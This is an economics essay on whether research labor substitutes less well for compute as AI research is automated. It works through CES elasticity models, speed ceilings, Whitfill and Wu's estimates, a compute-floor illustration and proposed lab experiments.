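# Why research labor may become a weaker substitute for compute as AI research is automated

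## What is being judged: how far research labor can replace compute

AI improves partly through bigger computers and partly through research, which includes developing better training methods, model designs and data, and the engineering that makes them work. The two main inputs to research are *research labor*, the thinking and engineering done by people or AI systems, and *research compute*, the computing power that laboratories use for experiments. Research compute excludes the power used to train final products or run AI researchers. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. Forecasters of AI progress use this measure because AI systems now do a growing share of the labor while chips remain scarce. They usually assume the elasticity is constant, but it may fall as AI takes over more of the research. Labor would then become an increasingly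 poor substitute for compute just as labor became plentiful.

Suppose a team has a hundred ideas for improving how it trains a model, plenty of researchers, and enough chips for ten full-size training runs. It can't test every idea at full size, but it can use labor to get more out of its compute. Researchers can try each idea in a *screening experiment*, a run that uses a hundredth of the compute of a full-size one. All hundred trials together then use as much compute as one full run, leaving nine for *validation runs*, which check at or near full scale whether the best ideas hold up. Researchers can also work out on paper which ideas deserve a trial, and watch the runs so they can stop any that are plainly failing.

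*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) points to careful design and selection of experiments as ways to trade labor for compute. A research note from the think tank Forethought, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), adds smaller runs, early stopping and optimizing every part of the software. A team with twice as many researchers would do more of all this and get more out of its chips. It's much less clear how much a team with a thousand times as many researchers would gain. Every experiment might by then be as small and as short as it can usefully be, leaving the team waiting for chips, or the extra thinking might turn up tricks that nobody has needed until now.

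### The elasticity and the speed ceiling

The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative marginal product changes by one percent, at a given level of output. An input's marginal product is the extra output from using a little more of it. A laboratory that minimizes its costs will buy chips and hire people until an extra dollar spent on either brings the same progress. If compute then gets one percent cheaper relative to wages, the laboratory will use σ percent more compute per researcher. When σ is near zero, the laboratory hardly changes the mix, because research needs the two inputs in nearly fixed proportions. Inputs with a σ below 1 are *complements*, and inputs with a σ above 1 are *substitutes*. No one has established the value for AI research. Whitfill and Wu's two models gave estimates of 2.58 and roughly zero from the same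 data.

To turn σ into a forecast, most writers use a CES function, short for "constant elasticity of substitution":

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here K is research compute, L is research labor and Y is the pace of software progress, each scaled to equal 1 today. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts at today's mix of the two inputs. The *substitution parameter* ρ is defined as (σ − 1)/σ, so σ = 1/(1 − ρ). It is negative when compute and labor are complements.

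If compute stays at 1 while labor grows without limit, and ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks toward zero, so the labor term vanishes and leaves α^(1/ρ). This is the *speed ceiling*, the fastest research can go, relative to today, with unlimited labor and fixed compute. With α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4, the ceiling is 0.5^(−2.5), a little under 6, so unlimited researchers, however clever, would make progress at most about six times as fast. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function K^α L^(1−α), which has no ceiling because it grows without limit as labor does.

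The last column below gives the ceilings for α = 0.5, the value that Forethought uses throughout. The columns before it apply the same formula to finite amounts of labor.

| ρ | σ | Pace with 2× labor | With 1,000× | With 1,000,000× | Speed ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.33 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 1.38 | 4.9 | 5.6 | about 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.40 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1.41 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
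| 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 32 | 1,000 | none |

With twice the labor, the pace is between 1.33 and 1.41 in every row of the table, and no laboratory could measure its own progress finely enough to tell most of those rows apart. With a thousand times the labor, the pace ranges from 2 to 32 across the same rows. Differences in σ that are too small to detect near today's mix of labor and compute therefore largely determine the pace far from it.

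The ceilings also depend heavily on α. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a cost-minimizing laboratory, an input's share of spending equals the percentage by which output rises when the laboratory adds one percent more of that input. For compute at today's mix, that percentage is α, so laboratory budgets can be used to estimate it roughly. The paper cites a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. Taken at face value, that would put α nearer two thirds, and the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 would drop from 32 to under 8. Training costs aren't research costs, so the lower ceiling isn't reliable, but the size of the drop shows that a ceiling means little unless its α is also given.

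### What automation changes

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic's AI system, Claude, was "leading" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leading" means that the system completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic does not claim full autonomy in any of the work it measured.

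OpenAI counts hours instead. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents in OpenAI's research organization worked fewer hours than people before June, but by mid-August were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for each day of human work.

Both companies are marking their own homework here, from internal records. Nor does either figure measure L in the sense that the formula needs, because an agent's hour may be worth much more or much less than a researcher's. In over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, someone at OpenAI had to step in at least once. At Anthropic, agents spend around 80 percent of their session time waiting for a person to answer, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*

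METR, an outside nonprofit that tests AI systems, has estimated the effect on progress, though not the amount of labor. It worked with Anthropic from August to October 2026 and concluded that the company's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR credited some 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, a share METR calls very uncertain. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR thought most useful. Even if the estimate is right, a speed-up of 1.9 is below the lowest ceiling in the table, so it is consistent with every row.

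For the elasticity, what matters is how automation alters labor itself. The obvious change is in quantity. Whitfill and Wu write total labor as

L = H + A·K_inf/c

where H is the number of human researchers and the second term is the number of AI copies at work. K_inf is the compute that the laboratory sets aside for running them, c is the compute that one copy needs at the starting level of software, and A is the quality of the algorithms. Staff at the leading laboratories has been growing two or three times a year, on the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect. Copies can multiply faster than that, because every gain in A produces more of them without a single new chip. Follow this for a few years and labor has grown by orders of magnitude while research compute has not.

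Automation also changes the kind of labor. Whitfill and Wu's formula counts each AI copy as one more researcher, but real AI researchers may think faster than people or be smarter. Economic estimates of σ don't measure the effect of such differences, because they come from firms adding more workers of the usual sort. Forethought takes this as a reason to expect weaker bottlenecks. But AI researchers may also be much more alike than human colleagues are, which is a reason to expect stronger bottlenecks.

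AI labor runs on chips, so unlike human labor it takes computing power away from experiments. OpenAI said in July 2026, in a statement that Cunningham and colleagues quote, that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. (OpenAI counts the agents' chips as research compute, a term that covers only experiments here.) The increase is less dramatic than it sounds, because a share that grew 100-fold must have started at 1 percent or less. Still, "fixed compute" in the formula has to mean the compute left for experiments after subtracting what the agents use.

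Forethought mentions a thought experiment, which it tentatively credits to Ryan Greenblatt, in which unlimited AI researchers replace an experiment by doing the neural network's arithmetic in their heads. In principle, then, labor can replace compute completely. Forethought grants that this isn't feasible in practice. The AI researchers also run on chips, and reasoning through the arithmetic would take far more compute than running the experiment. AI labor therefore reduces the total compute needed only if its thinking uses less compute than it saves.

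### One number for a range nobody has seen

The debate about a *software intelligence explosion* shows most clearly why the exact value matters so much. Such an explosion is a self-reinforcing acceleration of AI progress from better software alone, with hardware fixed. In Whitfill and Wu's model, algorithms improve at a rate proportional to A^φ × F^λ. F is the output of the CES function, φ captures whether new ideas get easier or harder to find as algorithms improve, and λ, which is at most 1, captures the penalty for having many researchers work in parallel.

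If σ is above 1, more AI labor keeps raising F, and an explosion requires only that φ + λ exceed 1, which Whitfill and Wu think is possible. If σ is below 1, F reaches its ceiling, and an explosion requires φ alone to exceed 1. A constant number of human researchers would then have been enough to cause an explosion, which they find fairly implausible. The forecast therefore depends on whether σ is above or below 1, and on whether it stays on that side.

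The model uses a single σ throughout. So does Forethought's, which set ρ to zero in an earlier report and favors a value between −0.2 and 0 in a later note. Forethought argues that the choice within that range makes little difference until labor has grown by about five orders of magnitude. That seems to understate the difference, because under Forethought's own formula, a thousandfold increase in labor already multiplies research output by 10 if ρ is −0.2 and by 32 if ρ is 0.

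(Readers will meet σ in other roles too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also fixes a single value between 0 and 1, but there it links the different tasks within research, and the model explicitly leaves out bottlenecks from experimental compute. A low σ in that paper is no evidence about labor and chips.)

Economists often estimate the elasticity in settings where the ratio of labor to capital varies by a factor of about two. Forecasters then extrapolate the result over several orders of magnitude, which Forethought's note acknowledges is "truly heroic". The table's first column of paces shows how little a factor of two can reveal. The CES form also assumes that σ is constant, and no one has checked whether this holds for AI research at a mix of a thousand AI researchers for every one today.

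Suppose σ is 0.9 now and falls to 0.7 by the time labor has grown a hundredfold. A forecaster who measured today's value perfectly but assumed it would stay constant would predict research progress that is too fast, and the data would not reveal the error. Even if σ is above 1 today, research will run into a ceiling that a constant-σ forecast rules out if σ later drops below 1 and stays there.

The word "elasticity" can refer to two different quantities here. Cunningham and colleagues write that the elasticities in their model may fall over time as critical inputs become bottlenecks, but they mean the percentage gain in progress from one percent more of an input, not σ. For labor, that gain falls under any constant σ below 1, as in the flattening rows of the table. OpenAI's remark that compute "may become more important over time as other bottlenecks diminish" is also consistent with a constant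 σ. A falling σ is a stronger claim, because it means that labor becomes a worse substitute for compute and progress flattens sooner than a forecaster would expect from even a careful measurement of today's σ.

Research labor may become a weaker substitute for compute as AI research is automated, though some writers expect the reverse because they think research methods will adapt to cheap labor. The case for a weaker substitute rests mainly on three claims. First, the easy ways to save compute, such as smaller runs and early stopping, run out. Second, some results appear only at large scale, so a laboratory can't replace the large run with more thinking. Third, AI researchers built from the same few models tend to have the same ideas, so adding a thousand more does little to replace experiments.

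## Telling a falling elasticity from other causes of slower progress

If any of these three claims is right, a laboratory that adds AI researchers much faster than chips will speed up less than it hoped. But the same shortfall could have other causes, such as good ideas getting scarcer or the diminishing returns that occur even when σ is constant. The shortfall is therefore weak evidence of a falling σ until these other explanations have been ruled out.

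### The exchange rate between labor and compute

An isoquant, or equal-output curve, shows every mix of research labor and research compute that gives the same pace of progress. Its slope is the amount of extra labor needed to make up for losing one unit of compute. That amount rises as the laboratory relies more on labor, and σ measures how quickly it rises. Knoblach and Stöckl (2019), in *What determines the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor?*, trace this way of defining σ to the economist Joan Robinson, who in 1933 measured it along a curve with output fixed. Holding output fixed excludes the effect of anything that speeds up or slows down research as a whole.

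In the CES function with α = 0.5, the exchange rate is (L/K)^(1/σ). A tenfold rise in labor per unit of compute multiplies the rate by 10^(1/σ), which is 10 when σ is 1, about 27 when σ is 0.7, and 100 when σ is 0.5. If σ is constant, the next tenfold rise multiplies the rate by the same factor. If σ falls as labor grows relative to compute, each tenfold rise multiplies the rate by a larger factor than the one before.

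Suppose a laboratory has three teams. The second has ten times as much labor per unit of compute as the first, and the third has a hundred times as much as the first. The laboratory takes a little compute away from each team and measures how much extra labor the team needs to keep its pace. The extra labor per unit of compute removed is that team's exchange rate. If σ is the same at all three mixes, the exchange rate rises by the same factor from the first team to the second as from the second to the third. If the second increase is by a larger factor, σ is lower where labor is plentiful. This experiment would be expensive to run properly, but the idea is useful because the other causes of a slowdown would not change these factors.

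### Slowdowns with no change in σ

**Diminishing returns.** In the CES function with ρ = −0.4, σ stays at 0.71 however much labor grows. Yet if labor grows a thousandfold while compute stays fixed, one more researcher adds about a 1,700th of what one more adds today. Even at σ = 1, where progress has no ceiling, the extra researcher adds only about a 32nd as much. As Knoblach and Stöckl point out, an input's marginal product approaches zero as the input grows whenever σ is 1 or less. Above 1 it still falls, but not below a certain positive level.

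So a laboratory has evidence of a falling σ only if the contribution of additional agents drops by more than predicted from the σ it measured beforehand, and none of the explanations below accounts for the difference. A report that its ten-thousandth agent contributes next to nothing isn't enough on its own.

**Ideas getting harder to find.** Some improvements can be made only once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives two examples that AI research has already made: removing duplicated text from web-scraped training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. Other improvements have a limit. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, the low-level code that runs on the chips is at 50 percent efficiency, so research can at most double its efficiency.

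When ideas get harder to find, researchers make less progress with the same effort, however they split it between thinking and experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the term A^φ represents this effect. It sits outside the function that combines labor and compute, so it changes the rate of progress associated with each equal-output curve but not the curve's shape. One test is to double a team's labor and compute together, which keeps the mix the same. If doubling both produces less progress than it used to, the cause isn't a fall in σ.

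The same check catches the penalty for working in parallel, λ, which also sits outside the function. Suppose σ is 0.83, which gives a speed ceiling of 32 when α is 0.5. With λ = 0.5, the pace of progress is the square root of what it would otherwise be, and the ceiling drops to 5.7. A σ of 0.71 with no penalty gives exactly the same ceiling. An analyst who saw progress level off there and ignored the penalty would get σ badly wrong. Doubling both inputs separates the cases, since the pace rises by a factor of 1.41 with the penalty and by 2 without it. (If only labor suffers from duplication, because AI researchers keep having the same ideas, the penalty belongs inside the function and can change how labor trades against compute.)

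Cunningham and colleagues say that output elasticities, the percentage gains from one percent more of an input, may fall. The one they discuss most is the response of research effort to more capable AI, and they write that the substitutability of labor and compute "controls how fast" it falls. At σ = 0.71 and α = 0.5, labor's output elasticity is 0.50 today. It falls to 0.28 with ten times the labor, 0.14 with a hundred times and 0.06 with a thousand times.

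In one of their own examples, training a model involves two necessary processes whose compute requirements add up, and AI helps improve only the second. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, overall efficiency A follows 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂. When the two are equally efficient, a one percent improvement in A₂ raises A by half a percent. The gain falls to 0.09 percent when A₂ is ten times A₁, and to 0.01 percent when it is a hundred times A₁. This formula is a CES function with σ = 0.5, so the output elasticity falls almost to zero while σ stays constant.

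One test for a falling σ uses the ratio of labor's output elasticity to compute's. If σ is constant at 0.71, each tenfold rise in labor divides this ratio by 2.5. If the ratio shrinks by a larger factor with each successive tenfold rise, σ is falling.

It's easy to misread real experiments on this point. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their results roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, and their returns diminished much faster than the returns to human labor. That sounds like labor failing to replace compute. But the spending covered the agents' experiments as well as their thinking, so both inputs were growing together. The agents ran out of improvements they could find, which is a different problem. (The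 curve also comes from a single run.)

Changing prices can be mistaken for a falling elasticity. A laboratory chooses its mix of labor and compute partly on cost, and automation greatly changes the cost of labor. In Whitfill and Wu's model, one AI researcher takes c/A units of compute to run, so algorithms that are ten times better cut its price, measured in compute, to a tenth. If σ is constant at 0.7, a cost-minimizing laboratory responds by using about five times as much labor per unit of research compute. Because that labor is a tenth of the price, spending on labor relative to experiments falls by half. Someone watching the budget would see experiments taking a growing share of the money and might conclude that compute was getting harder to replace, even though σ had not changed.

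Comparing the change in the mix of research labor and compute with the change in their relative price shows whether σ has fallen. If a one percent change in the relative price still shifts the mix by the same percentage as before, σ hasn't changed, however much the laboratory's mix has. If a laboratory can't buy all the chips it wants, the relevant price of compute is what another chip would be worth to it, which may be far above the market price.

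**A change in how much each input counts.** The weight α in the CES function can also change. In one version of their model, Whitfill and Wu count near-frontier experiments instead of raw research compute. A laboratory can run x·K/T of these experiments, where K is its research compute and T is the compute it uses to train frontier models. The *extrapolation factor*, x, is how many times smaller than a full-scale run an experiment can be and still predict the full-scale result. If T grows tenfold while K and x don't change, the laboratory can run only a tenth as many experiments. When σ is below 1, its ceiling also drops to a tenth. In terms of raw compute, this is still a CES function with the same σ, but with a heavier weight on compute. Compute becomes more valuable relative to labor by the same factor at every mix, so the jumps between the three teams don't change.

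Automation can similarly shift the weights in labor's favor. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* combines human and AI labor, with weights that depend on the share of research tasks AI can do. At σ = 0.61, the value in the paper's calibration, unlimited AI labor could multiply research output by about 6 if AI can do half the tasks, and by about 370 if it can do nine tenths. An analyst could easily mistake that increase for a rise in σ, even though σ stays at 0.61.

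### A different mix or different methods

Suppose the jumps between teams do get bigger, so that σ is lower at labor-rich mixes. Then σ can fall simply because the laboratory adds labor faster than compute and moves along its equal-output curve to a part that bends more sharply. Its methods needn't change, and buying enough chips to restore the old mix would bring σ back up. The CES function holds σ constant, but other production functions let it vary with the mix. Growiec and Muck (2019), in *Isoelastic Elasticity of Substitution Production Functions*, generalize the CES function so that σ changes by a fixed percentage for each one percent change in, for example, the ratio of capital to labor.

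*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* contains an example of this, though it concerns human and AI labor instead of labor and chips. Suppose AI can do half of all research tasks. As long as there is less AI labor than human labor, the two are perfect substitutes, because people can do whatever work AI doesn't. Once AI labor overtakes human labor, people are needed full time on the tasks AI can't do, and the elasticity drops from infinity to 0.61. The drop comes from the growth in AI labor, with no change in what people or AI can do.

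Alternatively, the curve itself may change shape, so that σ falls even at an unchanged mix. New methods, new kinds of research project or new rules about who may use the chips could cause this. Knoblach and Stöckl conclude from their literature review that the elasticity economists usually estimate depends on technology, institutions and shifts between activities, and so isn't an "immutable deep parameter". They are writing about whole economies, but a laboratory also moves people and chips between projects, so there's no obvious reason for its σ to be more permanent.

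To tell the two apart, the laboratory could give a team today's methods but the mix of labor and compute from a few years ago. If σ returns to its old value, the change in mix caused the fall. If σ stays low, the research itself has changed in some way that more chips alone won't undo. Both are likely to happen together, so it helps to have a model that separates their effects.

### A model with a compute floor

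The model below is an illustration that doesn't come from any published paper, and its numbers aren't estimates. Its one special assumption is a *compute floor*, m, the minimum research compute needed for one unit of research progress, however much labor is used. Whether such a floor exists depends on how far researchers can shrink their experiments and whether some findings need full-scale runs.

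Let k be the compute and l the labor used for one unit of progress, and suppose that

(k − m)·l = c

where c is a constant. Labor can replace only the compute above the floor. Halve that part and the laboratory needs twice the labor. With no floor, this is a Cobb–Douglas function with equal weights on the two inputs, so σ is 1 and there is no speed ceiling.

To find σ, start from l = c/(k − m). The slope of this curve gives the exchange rate, c/(k − m)² units of labor for one unit of compute. Now cut the compute above the floor by one percent:

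- Labor rises by one percent.
- The exchange rate rises by two percent, because it depends on the square.
- Total compute falls by (k − m)/k percent, which is less than one percent, because the floor doesn't shrink.

The ratio of labor to compute therefore rises by 1 + (k − m)/k percent, or 2 − m/k. Dividing by the two percent change in the exchange rate gives

σ = 1 − m/(2k)

When a lab uses far more compute than the floor m, the elasticity of substitution σ between labor and compute is close to 1. As labor replaces compute, the lab's compute k shrinks toward m and σ falls toward 0.5.

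A laboratory with total compute K and total labor L makes progress at a pace Y, so each unit of progress gets k = K/Y and l = L/Y. Putting these into the first equation gives cY² + mLY − KL = 0, and the positive solution is

Y = [−mL + √(m²L² + 4cKL)]/(2c)

With unlimited labor, each unit of progress uses only the floor, so the ceiling is K/m.

Suppose K = 1, m = 0.1 and c = 0.9, so that one unit of labor gives a pace of 1 and the ceiling is 10. At that starting point, σ is 0.95 and one percent more compute raises the pace by 10/19 of a percent. A forecaster who measured σ and this compute effect perfectly, but assumed a constant σ, would use a CES function with α = 10/19 and ρ = −1/19. The table compares this function with the original model.

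| Labor, with compute fixed | Pace with a compute floor | σ with a compute floor | Pace if σ stays at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.38 | 0.93 | 1.38 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 0.86 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 6.4 | 0.68 | 7.7 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.54 | 19 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.50 | 207 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 0.50 | about 200,000 |

The two paces differ by less than a tenth of a percent with twice the labor and by about 2 percent with ten times the labor. Both gaps are much smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up. Even with a hundred times the labor, where σ has already dropped to 0.68, the gap is only 21 percent. The forecaster's curve would fit the data closely over the range that anyone is likely to observe soon, even though its ceiling is about 20,000 times too high.

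The exchange rate gives somewhat more warning. If σ stays at 0.95, the exchange rate rises by a factor of 11 with every tenfold increase in labor. In the model with a floor, it rises by a factor of about 12.5 with the first tenfold increase, which would be hard to distinguish from 11, then by 20 with the second and 47 with the third. A laboratory that could measure exchange rates when labor is plentiful relative to compute would detect the fall in σ well before progress stopped speeding up.

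A constant σ does not always give forecasts that are too fast. With α = 0.5 and σ fixed at 0.83, a thousand times the labor gives a pace of 10, close to the 9.2 in the table. A forecaster who picks a constant below today's σ may therefore, only by luck, be about right for the first thousandfold increase in labor.

The analysis so far has held the floor fixed, but if there is a floor, it has probably risen as frontier models have grown. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train models has grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2010, faster than the growth they report for staff in recent years. If research compute has grown at anything like that rate, laboratories used to have much more labor per unit of compute than they have now. With a fixed floor, they would have been closer to their ceiling then, and σ would have been rising ever since. Extra researchers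 would also have been close to useless in the early 2010s, which is hard to believe.

A rising floor lowers σ even if labor doesn't grow. If m rises from 0.1 to 0.3 while labor and compute stay at 1, σ drops from 0.95 to 0.86 and the ceiling from 10 to 3.3. Better methods lower the floor, which raises σ, but growth in labor can outweigh this. Suppose labor grows a thousandfold while researchers find ways to halve the original floor to 0.05. The higher ratio of labor to compute would by itself lower σ from 0.95 to 0.54. The better methods raise it to 0.61, still well below where it started, and double the original ceiling to 20.

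For σ to stay at 0.95 while labor grows a thousandfold, the floor would have to shrink to about a 32nd of its original size. In general, when labor grows by some factor, the floor has to shrink by the square root of that factor. σ falls if research methods can't improve that fast, and whether they can is an empirical question.

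## Estimating the elasticity and detecting a change in it

Before anyone had estimated σ for AI research, forecasters had to use an estimate from another industry. *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2014) puts the elasticity between capital and labor in American manufacturing at about 0.7. With α = 0.5, that value would cap AI research at about five times today's pace. But nobody knows whether the elasticity in manufacturing is a good guide to the elasticity between compute and labor in AI research.

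Whitfill and Wu made the first estimate from AI companies themselves. They gathered headcounts, wages, compute and compute prices for DeepMind (2014–2024), OpenAI (2016–2024), Anthropic (2022–2024) and DeepSeek (2023–2024), with one observation per company per year. That gave them 27 observations. (The dates add up to 25, a discrepancy they don't explain.)

### Two answers from the same data

The method assumes that each laboratory does its research as cheaply as it can, so the ratio of the two marginal products equals the ratio of the two prices. For a CES function, taking logarithms of that condition gives

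ln(K/H) = σ·ln(w/r) + constant

Here K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and r is the price of a unit of compute. The slope of this line is σ. Each company gets its own constant, so lasting differences between companies don't affect the slope.

Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and research compute per employee rose more than proportionally. The estimated slope was 2.58, which would make labor and compute strong substitutes.

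There's an obvious objection, which Whitfill and Wu raise themselves: bigger frontier models need bigger experiments. That is why their second model counts near-frontier experiments, E = x·K/T, instead of raw compute, with T the training compute and x the extrapolation factor. One such experiment costs rT/x. Putting the new quantity and the new price into the same condition gives

ln(K/H) = σ·ln(w/r) + (1 − σ)·ln T + constant

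This time the estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. In theory σ cannot be negative, but this estimate is indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the laboratory also runs more near-frontier experiments.

Whitfill and Wu treat the extrapolation factor as fixed, so it only changes the constant term. If laboratories got better at extrapolating during the decade, though, the effect of that improvement is mixed in with the effects of prices and model size.

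The same facts can imply a σ above or below 1, depending on whether the input is measured as compute or as full-scale experiments. Suppose chips get ten times cheaper relative to wages and research compute per employee rises 380-fold. Then σ is log 380/log 10, or 2.58. Now suppose training runs grow 1,000-fold over the same period. A full-scale experiment becomes 100 times more expensive relative to wages, and the number of experiments per employee falls to 0.38 of what it was. A 100-fold price rise that cuts use by only 62 percent implies a σ of 0.21.

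Whitfill and Wu point out that if the first model were right, adding T to the regression shouldn't change the slope, but it changed the slope greatly. That is a good reason to distrust the first model's estimate of 2.58, but it gives little reason to trust the second model's −0.10, since both models could be wrong and the second is more affected by the weakest part of the data.

No company publishes how much compute it uses for research. The Information reported that OpenAI's research compute was a third of its training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that third to every company in every year. In the second model, if K is always T/3, then E is always x/3, which implies that every company could run the same number of near-frontier experiments in 2014 as in 2024. The training compute T also appears on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why the regression accounts for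 98 percent of the variation. The regression can then estimate only whether headcount moved with relative prices once T is taken into account. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio changed over time.

The one-third figure is disputable. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs, which makes the ratio of experiments to training nine to one instead of one to three. The two estimates probably draw the line between training and experiments in different places. A reader of an early version of Whitfill and Wu's paper also calculated that their method implies about $30 million of research compute for OpenAI over 2023 and 2024, but the company reportedly spent at least $1 billion in 2024 alone. Such errors don't affect the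 estimated elasticity if they are off by the same factor every year, because the constant absorbs them, but outsiders don't know whether the factor stayed the same.

The other inputs are rough too. The headcounts include operations and product staff. Wage data come from company accounts only for DeepMind up to 2023 and OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, and Whitfill and Wu filled in the rest from job postings, salary websites and news reports. They also had to guess which chips each company was using. When they allow for this guesswork, the standard error on the estimate of 2.58 nearly doubles, from 0.34 to 0.66.

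They reran both models in several ways. The table gives σ with its ordinary standard error in brackets.

| Sample or method | Counting raw compute | Counting near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Adjusted compute price | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
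| Local wages as instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. That is hard to reconcile with the estimate of 0.89, which is below 1 while the rest of its column is above 1. The estimate probably drops because better algorithms let each chip do more research, so the effective price of research compute fell faster than the rental price. The same change in the mix of labor and compute then corresponds to a bigger change in price, which makes the slope flatter. So even someone who rejects the second model can't be confident that labor and compute are substitutes.

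### Why these estimates can't show a fall

Each regression fits a single σ to the whole period. If σ had halved in 2019, the estimate would blend the old and new values, and nothing in the result would show that σ had changed.

The estimate for 2020 onward is the closest thing to a test of the theory. It is 1.49, down from 2.58, but its standard error is 0.67, so it is compatible with no decline and also with a decline to 0.7. Even a real decline would be odd support for the theory, because labor was getting scarcer relative to compute.

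More generally, past data don't cover the conditions that automation will create. Automation will give laboratories more labor per unit of compute, but in the first model the companies' labor per unit of compute fell. In the second model, labor per experiment rose, because staff grew and the model holds the number of experiments constant. But staff doubled or tripled each year, which gives only four to nine times as much labor per experiment after two years, while the forecasts involve a thousand or a million times as much.

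Whitfill and Wu also assume that AI contributed nothing to research before 2025, which they consider very defensible up to 2023 and borderline for 2024. Their estimate therefore describes how well human labor substitutes for compute, and it may not apply to AI researchers.

When an early version of the paper appeared online, one commenter worried that σ might not be constant, because a forecast has to extrapolate over many orders of magnitude of growth and over the change from human to AI labor. A co-author agreed that this was a problem both for estimating σ and for predicting an intelligence explosion, and suggested that if σ falls over time, progress might accelerate explosively until σ drops below 1 and the explosion fizzles. So the researchers who produced the only direct estimates consider a falling σ possible, but they can't detect one in their data.

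### Substitution or a change in methods

More years of data alone wouldn't be enough to estimate the elasticity. As Oberfield and Raval summarize, Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez (1978) proved in *Measurement of the elasticity of factor substitution and bias of technical change* that the elasticity can't be recovered from a time series of only output, inputs and marginal products. The obstacle is technical change that favors one input, meaning any change in methods that makes compute more or less valuable relative to labor when the ratio of compute to labor stays the same.

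Suppose compute gets ten times cheaper relative to wages over five years and laboratories respond by using 20 times as much of it per researcher. If methods haven't come to favor either input, σ is log 20/log 10, or 1.3. But a σ of 0.7 fits the data equally well if the lower price accounts for a fivefold increase and a shift toward methods that need more compute accounts for the remaining factor of four. We can't tell from prices and quantities alone which explanation is right.

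If compute again gets ten times cheaper over the following five years but its use per researcher rises only fivefold, an analyst who ignores technical change will conclude that σ has fallen from 1.3 to 0.7. Another analyst could say that σ was 0.7 all along and that the shift toward compute-intensive methods ended.

Whitfill and Wu's two models illustrate this problem. The first gives an elasticity of 2.58. The second, which alone allows for research needing more compute as frontier models grow, gives −0.10. The gap suggests that the estimate depends heavily on that choice. León-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2012) found the same problem in models of whole economies, using algebra and simulations to show that a wrong assumption about technical progress can substantially bias the estimated elasticity. Detecting a *change* in σ requires the right assumption for both periods.

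The standard solution is to find price changes unrelated to the bias of technical change. Whitfill and Wu tried this with the general level of skilled wages where each company hires, arguing that local wages affect what a laboratory pays but not how its research works. This addresses one problem, which is that if researchers became better at using compute, companies would both pay them more and give them more chips, and an analyst could mistake that for substitution. The estimates barely changed, as the last row of the table shows.

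But local wages affect only one of the two prices in the ratio, and much of the change in the ratio came from cheaper chips. Cheaper chips are also one reason laboratories train bigger models and need bigger experiments, so it's hard to see how a fall in the price of compute could be independent of growth in the compute that research needs.

### Experiments that could detect a fall

A laboratory can avoid this problem by setting the inputs itself. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of labor and experimental compute, though they note that this would be expensive. Whitfill and Wu say they plan randomized trials. All the teams have the same methods available at any one date, so differences in pace between them come from the inputs (and from luck), and prices don't matter.

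To detect a fall in the elasticity, the laboratory has to run the trial at more than one mix of labor and compute, and then repeat it. Suppose half the teams get the usual mix and the other half get ten times as much labor per unit of compute. Within each half, some teams chosen at random receive 10 percent more labor, others receive 10 percent more compute, and the rest get nothing extra. The laboratory repeats the whole trial two years later. The results below are invented.

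| Date and mix | Gain from 10% more labor | Gain from 10% more compute | Labor worth one unit of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First date, usual mix | 5.0% | 5.0% | 1 |
| First date, 10× labor per unit of compute | 4.0% | 6.0% | 15 |
| Second date, usual mix | 2.0% | 4.0% | 2 |
| Second date, 10× labor per unit of compute | 0.6% | 5.4% | 90 |

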